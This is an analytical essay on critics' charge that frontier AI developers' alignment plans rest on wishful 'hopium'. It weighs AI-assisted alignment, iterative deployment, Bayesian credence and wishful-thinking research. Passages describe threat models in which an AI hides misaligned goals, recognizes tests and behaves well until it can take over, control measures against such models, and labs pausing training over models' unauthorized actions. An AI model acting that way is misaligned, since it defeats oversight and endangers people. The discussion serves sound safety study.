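# The "hopium" charge against AI developers' alignment plans, and the replies

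## The plans under attack and what "hopium" means

Critics say the leading AI companies expect to keep far more capable AI systems safe mainly because they want to believe they can. The critics call this "hopium", internet slang that combines "hope" and "opium" and means a comforting belief without adequate grounds. They make the charge against three plans: having AI systems do the safety research, learning from each system once people are using it, and leaving the hardest problems until they arise.

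The companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Their problem is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check its work. That last condition matters little for a chatbot that drafts letters, a great deal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and even more for superintelligence. Most researchers use AGI to mean AI that can do essentially any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

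### Why a method that works today might fail later

The standard way to align a language model is to train it on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rate highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports an early success with InstructGPT, a family of models trained this way. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model a hundred times larger that had no such training. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. But InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, was not always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful requests.

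The method depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can for a short summary, but finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper may take an expert weeks, and some flaws will slip through. When raters miss a flaw, training rewards the flawed answer, and over many rounds the model may come to produce whatever looks right to them. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation and wrote that it did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI.

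Good behaviour by models that could not seize power is also weak evidence about a system that could, just as a bookkeeper who has never had access to the company's accounts has not shown that he can be trusted with them. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, an essay by someone who basically trusts current models, traces most of that trust to the models' inability to seize power now even if they tried.

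Both difficulties are cases of a generalization gap, the difference between the conditions in which developers test a system and those in which it must be safe. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the gap exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to automate alignment research. He writes in *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that current techniques will not scale to superhuman systems. In the same passage he says that he is not a "doomer" and is optimistic about muddling through. He and the critics disagree about whether the plans can overcome the gap.

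### AI-assisted alignment research

In OpenAI's 2022 plan, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu conceded that nobody knew a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. OpenAI therefore set the smaller goal of building and aligning a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can, and letting it help with the rest.

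In the first of the plan's three parts, OpenAI would keep training models with human feedback. In the second, it would train models to help people evaluate other models, mainly through recursive reward modelling. Some tasks are too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarizing a book they have not read. Developers first train a model on an easier task, summarizing single chapters. People then use the chapter summaries to judge a summary of the whole book, and their judgments train the next model, which can help with something harder. In one of the company's experiments, a model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The model's comments also helped with summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong.

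Critics attack the last part of OpenAI's plan. As the models improved, they would take over more of the research, from having ideas to running the studies, while human researchers shifted to reviewing it. Ultimately OpenAI wanted to hand over almost all of the intellectual labour, with each generation of systems helping to align the next.

OpenAI's plan assumes that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, particularly with AI help. It also assumes that the research assistant needs only human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that such a narrower system is easier to align than a general one or one much smarter than people. OpenAI also pointed out that language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and that straight out of training they are not independent agents with their own goals in the world. This last premise is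 weaker now, since developers train their models to work as agents.

OpenAI also listed the plan's weak points. AI help with evaluation might amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. If progress comes in jumps, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. The hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with the training signal, which is the plan's focus. OpenAI said it was underinvested in robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Most seriously, the least capable model that can give real help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use without being aligned first. In that case, OpenAI conceded, its systems would not be much help.

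The plan describes it as "likely" that existing ideas would be enough for an intermediate step, building systems aligned well enough to advance alignment research substantially. It gives no probability for the final step, in which the successors of those systems keep a superintelligence aligned. Anyone who accuses OpenAI of believing too strongly has to say which of the two beliefs they mean.

### Iterative deployment and deferral

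Iterative deployment means releasing a series of systems and correcting what goes wrong with each before releasing the next. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition gives society time to adapt and that developers learn best through quick cycles of release and correction. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), the company said it had changed its mind about how AGI would arrive. It had once expected a single, sudden break that it had to rehearse for, and had treated its 2019 model GPT-2 with a caution that later looked excessive. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to study the current one.

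The argument therefore depends on a forecast that each new system will resemble the last closely enough for experience to carry over. If a new system can do something different in kind, such as recognizing when it is being tested, the loop may give no warning before its reassuring results stop being true. The plan also needs failures to be small enough that the developer survives them and can still make corrections.

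Deferral means leaving a safety problem until the systems that pose it are near or present. It is more a feature of the other two plans than a separate plan, and no frontier developer has published a document under that name. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it expected to encounter alignment problems not seen in current systems, some that it could foresee and some entirely new. In the 2025 statement it considered a future in which the risks of a model outweigh the benefits, and promised to "work hard to figure out how to mitigate those risks". It named testing in secure settings, limiting access to trusted users, and releasing tools that the AI has developed in place of the AI itself as likely measures. These measures would limit the damage that a misaligned system could do, but would not align it.

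The ordinary engineering case for deferral is that people waste effort when they try to solve problems they cannot yet observe. But the three plans depend on one another. A developer who defers a problem relies on iterative deployment to reveal it in time and on AI-assisted research to solve it quickly. All three plans work better if progress is smooth, so a wrong assumption about smoothness would damage them all.

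### The companies do not share one plan

Most of the documents discussed so far come from OpenAI, and critics sometimes treat them as the position of the whole industry. Google DeepMind's main statement, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is structured differently. In it, Rohin Shah and colleagues plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They accept "observe and mitigate", which is close to iterative deployment, for most risks. They reject it for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, arguing that it would be unacceptable to wait for such a harm to occur, and call for precautions in advance.

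The DeepMind paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model through better training and "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge AI, much as in OpenAI's second step. The second is to treat the model as a possible adversary, monitoring it and limiting its access so that it does little harm even if the training has failed. Shah and colleagues also list their assumptions, including "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. A developer with this second line of defence is not simply trusting its training to work, but it may still be too confident that the defence would hold against a system much smarter than the people and programs watching it.

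Anthropic's best-known current document is what it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models and which it uses to train them. Fortune (2026) named the constitution as one of the things that set Anthropic's models apart from those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The January 2026 version replaced a list of principles with an approach that mostly gives reasons for behaving well, while keeping firm rules for a few cases with very high stakes. Under it, a model whose aims conflict should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of even its other ethical commitments, because current training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The constitution therefore sets a goal for training and a safeguard in case training falls short, but it contains no forecast of success with superintelligence. In an older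 statement, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described scenarios ranging from alignment being fairly easy to its being impossible, and did not commit to any of them.

A charge that fits one of these documents may therefore not apply to the others. Publishing a plan gives critics something to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, disagreed with OpenAI's 2022 plan but strongly supported the decision to publish it, according to their colleague Rob Bensinger. He summed up the plan as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". Yudkowsky and Soares also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans.

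### Where the word comes from and who has used it

Word Histories' *‘hopium’* (2026) traces the word to a one-line joke in the London magazine *Fun* of 6 February 1864, which named "Hope-ium" as the best drug in the pharmacopoeia. An American newspaper asked in 1873 who did not deal in it "these hard times". In these early puns the drug is fairly harmless, something everybody takes to get by. The tone is harsher in a 1988 book by David Chidester, a scholar of religion, about Jim Jones and the Peoples Temple, whose members died in the mass suicide and murder at Jonestown in 1978. There the addicts are people who worship the gods of conventional religion, and the "hopium" is myth. The word spread after 2008, when opponents of Barack Obama used it against his campaign and its "Hope" poster.

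The Collins dictionary, as quoted in Grammarphobia's *Are 'hopium' and 'copium' nope-iums?* (2026), defines hopium as a substance that people with an "unrealistically optimistic outlook" have supposedly swallowed. "Copium" is for people who stay too optimistic after a defeat or disappointment. Hopium is about the future, so it is the right insult for a plan that nobody has carried out yet.

Critics who call a plan "hopium" accuse its supporters of being more optimistic than the facts allow, and of holding on to that optimism because it comforts them. Critics can establish the first accusation by examining the facts, but the second is a claim about the supporters' psychology and needs its own evidence.

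Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, is the named critic who uses the word most clearly in the dispute over AI. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, attacked the "entente" strategy, under which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly to stay ahead of China. He associated it with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with the RAND Corporation. He called it a "hopium" war because he thinks the world is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. He was criticizing a geopolitical race and named none of the three plans, although his reason would count against them too. He argued for the first accusation, that the optimism goes beyond the facts, and largely left motives alone. He wrote that whether a wish to avoid regulation lies behind the case for speed was a question for a separate analysis, and added only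 that tobacco and oil companies had found creative arguments against regulation.

Other critics make related but different charges without using the word. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun has too few specifics to criticize in detail, and call this a "common affliction" of alignment plans. Their objection is to the content of the plans, and would stand even if the planners privately had serious doubts. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* says that justifications for the recent optimism "seem lacking" to people who rate the danger as high, which is closer to the first half of the hopium charge.

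The most widely heard recent accusation came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Gambling is a different fault from hopium, because a gambler may know the odds exactly and still be wrong to risk the stake, especially when it belongs to other people.

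### Hope, credence and wishful credence

Three terms help distinguish these faults. A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100%. To hope for an outcome is to want it while thinking it possible but not certain. Hope implies no particular credence, so a patient can hope for a recovery she thinks is only 5% likely. A wishful credence is higher than the evidence supports because the person wants the claim to be true. Taken literally, the hopium charge is an accusation of wishful credence.

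People in this field often have hope without high confidence. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, published an essay called *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on his blog, Cold Takes. He had already argued there that the risk of AI systems defeating all of humanity is real and large, and in the essay he repeated that misalignment is a serious danger. But he rejected the inference that, because nobody has yet worked out how to align an AI, everyone is doomed if powerful AI comes soon.

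Suppose four researchers work on the same plan for aligning a superintelligence. Ada thinks it has a 20% chance of success, but she works on it because every alternative she knows of looks worse. Ben thinks the chance is 80% and can explain the experiments and arguments behind his estimate. Clara also sincerely believes it is 80%, but she has seen nothing that would justify more than 20%. She believes the higher figure because she could not bear the lower one. Dev believes 20%, like Ada, but says 80% in public because investors are listening.

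Only Clara fits the charge. Ada may be wrong to take part in something so dangerous, but her credence is reasonable, so a critic who thinks she is wrong should argue about the danger and the alternatives. Ben may have misread his experiments, but that would be an ordinary error that somebody can show him. Dev's belief follows the evidence, but he misstates what he believes, and the remedy is to disclose it. Real people rarely fit just one of these cases. Somebody with Ben's experiments may also have Clara's fears, and may not be able to say how much each contributes to his 80%.

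From outside, Ben, Clara and Dev are hard to tell apart, because all three give the same number. Their reasons have to do the work, and there is a standard measure of how much a reason is worth. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The rule for changing one's mind is then a multiplication:

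new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ada learns that today's best model has passed a demanding set of honesty tests. If the plan will work on a superintelligence, she thinks there is a 95% chance that a model of today would pass. If the plan will fail later, she puts the chance at 76%, because such a plan might still do well now, while people can check the model's answers. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.76, or 1.25, so her odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.31. The good result should therefore raise her credence that the plan will work only slightly, from 20% to 24%.

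To get from 20% to 80% she would need odds of 4, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16. Thirteen separate results like the first would be enough if they were independent. They probably are not, because current models are easy to supervise, which would produce passes in all of them whether or not the plan is sound. A single test that a failing plan would pass only 6% of the time would provide nearly all the evidence she needs. But if a system could recognize a test and had hidden goals that it could advance by passing, it would pass whether or not the plan was sound. The ratio would then be 1, and a perfect score would not change her estimate.

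Clara's jump from 20% to 80% on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 is an example of a wishful credence. But a final credence of 80% would not prove wishful thinking in a stranger, who might have started at 76% and correctly moved to 80% after the same test. The critic would then have to ask where the 76% came from.

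## The argument that the plans rest on hope

Critics have been asking developers where their confidence comes from since at least 2022. They seldom set out the hopium charge as one argument, but their complaints fit together as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The plans depend on steps that nobody has shown will work on superintelligent systems.
2. Developers speak or act with more confidence than the evidence supports.
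3. The best explanation of the excess is that they want the plans to work.

Therefore outsiders should give little weight to developers' estimates of success.

Proof that a developer's optimism is wishful would show only that outsiders learn nothing from hearing about it. It would not show that the plan will fail, because people can believe a true thing for a bad reason. If a company would announce an 80% chance of success whether or not its experiments supported the figure, the announcement is not evidence either way, and a listener should ignore it and look at the experiments. To show that the plans are dangerous, critics have to argue from the unproven steps in them.

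### Steps that nobody has shown will work

Developers acknowledge that the steps in their plans are unproven. OpenAI did so in 2022 and again in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the second admission in *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to its case against building superintelligence. MIRI adds that OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it, following mass resignations, and that Jan Leike, who had led the team, accused the company of cutting corners on safety and depriving the team of resources.

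Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, made a similar admission in September 2026, the day after Coxon announced his resignation. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

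In 2022, when Bensinger passed on the challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans, he reported Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Bensinger explained that writing a plan makes a project state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and see which new findings should change the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect events to follow any plan, and they accepted that a company might blur some details to protect its research. But they wanted something more concrete than deferring the problem with a promise to build AGI and then be especially conscientious about safety. Both companies have published a good deal since, though according to Hubinger, Anthropic still lacks the part of a plan that deals with superintelligence.

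In a 2023 essay, Aschenbrenner objected that AI companies were improvising their approach to alignment. He counted perhaps 300 alignment researchers in the world, against at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, and about seven on the relevant team at OpenAI. He discussed the companies' approach mainly through OpenAI's 2022 plan, and thought it was the closest thing anyone had to a plausible plan. But he said it amounted to "improvise as we go along and cross our fingers", which he would have accepted as a fallback but not as the main plan. He thought it would work only if progress were slow and coordinated enough for weaker systems to align stronger ones. He also expected that a company would end up unable to tell whether its system was aligned, and would have to either gamble or hold back a system it could have used safely.

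Yet Aschenbrenner was optimistic, and wanted an effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced covid vaccines. He reasoned that the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that alignment was intractable, because so little serious work had gone into it. That is a fair inference, but for the same reason there is little evidence that the problem is tractable.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks he can reject the central plan without any technical argument. The plan, which he calls "alignment bootstrapping", is to use slightly superhuman AI to align superintelligence. Dickens (2025) argues in *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous* that a company that adopts this plan is admitting that it does not expect to solve the problem itself, and is relying on a technique that nobody has ever used. He compares it to a Moon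 programme in a world without metalworking, where all rockets are made of wood. The engineers do not know what material could survive burning fuel, but they reassure everyone that they have moved from maple to oak.

The engineers in the wooden rocket comparison are measuring the wrong kind of progress. Oak may be better than maple, but switching to better woods will never produce steel. The comparison fits if good behaviour in today's models is a different kind of thing from alignment in a superintelligence and only resembles it while people can check the answers. Developers and critics disagree about whether that is so, and the comparison therefore illustrates Dickens's view without adding evidence for it.

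Dickens also offers the rules of thumb that a problem of unknown difficulty is harder than you think and that an untried technique is less effective than you think. Taken literally, these cannot be right, because someone who had already raised her estimate of the difficulty would have to keep raising it forever. They make sense as advice to people who have not yet allowed for the usual overoptimism about new projects. His last rule is not to go ahead when the difficulty and the method are both unknown and failure would be catastrophic. Someone could accept that rule and still agree with every probability the developers state.

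But unproven steps are normal in research. When the United States set out in 1961 to land people on the Moon, its engineers had yet to build or test most of what they would need. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned the Apollo spacecraft before flying a crew in it. Critics who find the unproven steps in the alignment plans alarming in a way that Apollo's were not must also argue that nobody could correct a failure once it happened.

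MIRI's argument for the charge is that developers cannot practise on many of the problems that matter for superintelligence, because those problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. A capable system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to behave well until it could take over. Developers would therefore find out whether their methods work only when a system could take over, and if the methods failed then, there may be nobody left to try again. MIRI calls this having to solve problems on the "first critical try". It thinks that plans to use unaligned AI to align superintelligence are unsound, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at upward of 90%.

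Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, accepts half of this argument, that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then, which he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates with the first claim. A surgeon has only one chance at a particular operation, but she has usually learned a great deal from earlier patients.

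Yudkowsky has compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. Its owners can learn from it while it is small and harmless, but they must have drawn the right lessons by the time it can burn the city down, whether it takes a day or ten years to mature. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, replied that this shows only that the two situations differ, not that the lessons will probably fail. A machine built in America, he argued, usually works in Australia, so critics have to explain why a safety method would stop working once an AI is able to take over. Shlegeris granted that they have a clear explanation if the AI is already working against its developers, because it would then wait to act until it could succeed.

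Yudkowsky answered with illustrative numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the systems whose failures people survive and the first system whose failure they would not survive. Developers notice early signs of twelve of these changes and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six that nobody has foreseen. If each of the six independently had a 10% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 50% each, it would be less than 2%. Nobody has measured how many such surprises there will be or how dangerous they are, so the argument shows why an optimist needs evidence about them, but it does not establish a figure like MIRI's 90%.

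### Where the excess confidence is supposed to be

A company's public tone, its conduct or the probabilities its people state may show too much confidence. Critics often move between the three, although the evidence for each is quite different.

The charge is weakest when it concerns what safety researchers at Anthropic say they believe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, and writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety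 team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of what they are building.

Before the public row, Hubinger had already set out his doubts in a 2025 document for Anthropic's staff. He then published a version of it, writing as evhub (2025), under the title *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In it he judged that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but said that he remained very worried about future ones. He therefore did not treat good behaviour in current models as proof that the problem was solved.

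This does not clear everyone. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but OpenAI's had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. In March 2026 Dickens complained that senior alignment researchers at AI companies had called the plan to have AI solve alignment "a very good plan". Their description is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's remarks, unless they meant the plan was good compared with the alternatives. The company is also not committed to doubts that employees express only for themselves. Anthropic had not issued a corporate response to Coxon's resignation when The Next Web reported it.

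Critics have a stronger case when they point to the companies' public tone. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, November 2026), Soares described an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Days or weeks earlier, Hubinger had answered yes to practically the same question and given a number. The two men may not disagree, because some people would call 10% "not all that high". But the interview would probably have left a television viewer less worried than a reader of Hubinger's post.

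Tone also changes with the audience. In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the companies admit catastrophic risks yet offer "no convincing technical solutions". He did not think the two executives had played down the danger that day. In a later open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) described their speeches as very similar to his, but objected that they had not acted on what they said.

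Most of Dickens's evidence is about how companies and society are handling AI. His March 2026 essay contrasts the Apollo programme, whose engineers worked out minute details and planned for remote possibilities, with the world's response to covid. He thinks the response to AI looks like the response to covid. He writes that work on AI capabilities gets over a hundred times as much investment as work on safety, and that AI Lab Watch, which grades the companies on safety, fails every one of them in almost every category. Cryptographers commonly give experts two to five years to attack a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, and he sees nothing comparable in AI. He also argues that companies drop safety commitments when these become hard to keep. His most recent example was the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed its earlier commitments to pause development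 under certain conditions. He concludes that if people do solve alignment under these conditions, it will be because they were lucky. He cannot see how the chance of extinction could be below 25% on the current course.

Dickens says that companies "behave as if" they were nearly 100% confident that the problems are not hard. But behaviour is a poor guide to belief here. A company that thought alignment was easy would spend little on it, but so might one that thought it was very hard and feared losing to a rival. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. It is also hard to infer a single level of confidence from the companies' record. In September 2026, Nolan reports, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, yet OpenAI had begun to train a significantly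 more powerful model on 28 August.

If a company neglects a precaution that would hardly slow it down, competition does not explain the neglect, and it is more likely that the company underrates the danger or is careless. Dickens asserts in a footnote that there are several alignment problems of this kind, but does not say there which ones he means. A documented list of them would strengthen his case more than the spending ratio does.

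He also describes a pattern of reasoning that critics could look for in writing. People decide that alignment is too hard to get right in one attempt, conclude that they need to solve it by trial and error, and then assume that trial and error is possible. The last step does not follow, and anyone who took it would be believing something because they needed it to be true. But Dickens names nobody who reasons this way, and OpenAI's 2025 case for iterative deployment relies instead on the fairly gradual progress the company had seen since GPT-2. That progress is some evidence, though it may be a poor guide to superintelligence.

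### The "least bad plan" defence

Dickens himself states the best defence of a developer who goes ahead. The developer can argue that its plan may well fail and kill everyone, but that if it does not build superintelligence, another company will build it with worse methods, and the danger will be greater. He thinks people who argue this way are wrong, but says he at least understands them.

If developers sincerely hold this view, they are in Ada's position, and the charge of wishful credence does not apply to them. Their case for going ahead requires only that one risk be lower than another, and both can be high. Dickens gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of everyone dying if Anthropic builds superintelligence first, and a 75% chance if xAI or Meta does. That person could want Anthropic to win while thinking its plan is as likely to fail as to succeed. Developers who use this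 defence therefore concede much of what critics say about the plan itself. The defence is also no reason to think that the overall risk is low. Dickens presses this point because everyone he knows of who wants to race seems to put the risk at about 25% or less.

Even on those figures, the defence has to assume that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race much more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of winning if it takes part. The overall risk is then halfway between 50% and 75%, or 62.5%, which is 12.5 points lower than if it stayed out. But if its presence makes everybody hurry, and the hurry adds more than 12.5 points to the risk whoever wins, the world would have been safer without it.

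In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique of the company's approach, CA23 acknowledges that commercial success brings Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. Based on how things stand now, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

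In November 2025, Dickens knew of nobody directly working on superintelligence or its alignment who had given the "least bad" defence in that capacity. The posts by Hubinger and Marks ten months later came close, but he wants companies to put that defence in their official plans. He argues that every major safety proposal should open with a warning such as "This is a frighteningly risky plan that we are not at all confident in". He also wants the company to say that it would rather slow down together with the others, and to push for global regulation so that it no longer has to take the risk.

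His reason is that governments and the public read a calm roadmap, conclude that the experts have the matter in hand, and do not act. Unless they act, every cautious developer goes on believing that it has no alternative to racing. The belief that nobody will coordinate thus helps to make itself true, and a company that understates the difficulty helps to create the circumstances it later gives as its excuse. Soares draws a similar conclusion. He is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others, but he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible "to change the circumstances".

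The companies have taken some steps toward pacing AI development. Amodei has published an essay on how to pace frontier AI, and in October 2026 the press obtained a draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Responding to criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that some of the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with this response. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Benton points out that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could also face antitrust liability.

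In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a research infrastructure lead who left Anthropic that year, describes another weakness in the defence that "others would do worse": it can come to justify more over time. If you believe that your company is the one most likely to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and it becomes easier to justify compromising on safety to do so. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. The same defence could have supported each of these positions.

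Bengio rejects the defence outright because he thinks no company or country is prepared to build such AI safely. This does not fully answer the defence, since a developer can agree that nobody is prepared and still claim to be better prepared than the rest. Mowshowitz makes the stronger objection that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

The defence that others would do worse also depends on developers' estimates of how careful they are, how careless their rivals are and how unlikely a general halt is. All three estimates favour carrying on, so a critic can ask again whether the developers hold them because of the evidence or because they want to continue.

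Critics state this claim about motive more often than they support it. One reader replied to Aschenbrenner's 2023 essay that he had seen no coherent argument that alignment was solvable, only people "desperate to believe" it because the alternative was so alarming. MIRI writes of researchers with strong incentives to lie about their favourite proposals, "both to themselves and to regulators". Bengio, speaking only about himself, says that for years he fell into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

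AI company leaders could be confident without deceiving themselves. Dickens says that pessimists rarely reach powerful positions at these companies, so the people in charge may be optimistic because optimists got the jobs. Others may have misread the evidence. Distinguishing wishful thinking from these explanations requires evidence about how people form beliefs when they badly want something to be true.

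## Whether hope explains the confidence, and whether that matters

The last premise of the hopium argument is that developers are overconfident because they want their plans to work. It assumes that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win the presidential election, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) cite these figures, and similar ones for football fans and professional investment managers, in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, a review of research on wishful thinking. But they warn that such figures do not show that the wish came first. Voters who have mostly heard good things about a candidate may like him and expect him to win for the same reason, and some people come to prefer whoever looks likely to win. Likewise, a researcher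 who already thinks alignment is tractable is more likely to join a company attempting it, so she may have been optimistic before she had a stake in the company.

### Wishes in the laboratory

To test whether wishes change expectations, experimenters have to control what people wish for. In the usual design, a person learns what share of a pack are picture cards and whether drawing one will win or lose a point, then says whether she expects to draw one. In a 1951 experiment with children, one pack had a picture on one card in ten. Almost half the children expected to draw a picture from it if that would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. In 1953, another experimenter ran the game with undergraduates, using packs with various shares of marked cards, and 61% expected to pick a marked card when it would win points, compared with 48% when it would lose them.

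Krizan and Windschitl combined twelve such results from adults and found that the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. If 40% of people predict a card that would cost them money, for example, about 60% will predict the same card when it would pay them. When experimenters asked how likely the card was or how confident people felt, instead of asking them simply to predict the outcome, wanting the card made almost no difference on average, with a pooled effect of 0.01 standard deviations across nine results. People who must choose between two equally likely cards have no other basis for choosing, so they may name the one they want without thinking it more likely.

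Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995), in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, had already tried several ways to produce the effect. In four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. The estimates were no higher when that colour meant a gain than when it meant a loss. In two more experiments, people read stories about two contestants, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one contestant more appealing did not make readers think that contestant more likely to win. There was slight evidence of wishful thinking only when readers stood to win money themselves. In the last experiment, people estimated the probability that the Dow Jones average would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would win a prize if it did and others if it did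 not, and all were rewarded for accuracy. The people who wanted a large move did not think it more likely. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Wishful thinking in predicting world cup results*, later studied football predictions and called the effect "still elusive".

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire, if it has any effect, changes which evidence comes to mind, not the probability people assign once they have the evidence in front of them. That would explain why the effect is so weak for cards and beads, where people can see all the evidence. Alignment is more like a lawsuit, with much evidence on both sides and no agreed rule for weighing it. In experiments on pre-trial bargaining, people who played the plaintiff predicted a larger award from the judge than people who played the defendant, even though both had an incentive to predict accurately. Krizan and Windschitl pooled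 five results from settings more natural than games of chance and also found a small effect, of 0.20 standard deviations.

If Bar-Hillel and Budescu are right, a critic who suspects wishful thinking in a plan should look for what the plan leaves out. OpenAI's 2022 plan does fairly well on that test, since it listed its own weak points. The card experiments also suggest that critics should treat a flat promise, such as an executive's "we will solve this," differently from a stated probability, such as a researcher's "I put it at 20%." The executive may be voicing a wish, as the card players did, but wishes hardly affected stated probabilities in the laboratory.

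Still, nobody in these experiments was forecasting the success of their own life's work. Krizan and Windschitl think people restrain their wishful thinking when they know that events will soon prove them right or wrong. A card is turned over within seconds, but a forecast about superintelligence may go untested for years, and in the worst case nobody would survive to see that it was wrong. Wishes may therefore influence such forecasts more. But the reviewers left out every study in which people could influence the outcome, because there a wish can be a good reason for confidence. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder, and may be right to expect a better result. Developers also have some influence over whether their plans work. How much their determination should raise their confidence depends on whether alignment is the sort of problem that effort can solve, which is part of what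 they and the critics disagree about.

### Late theses

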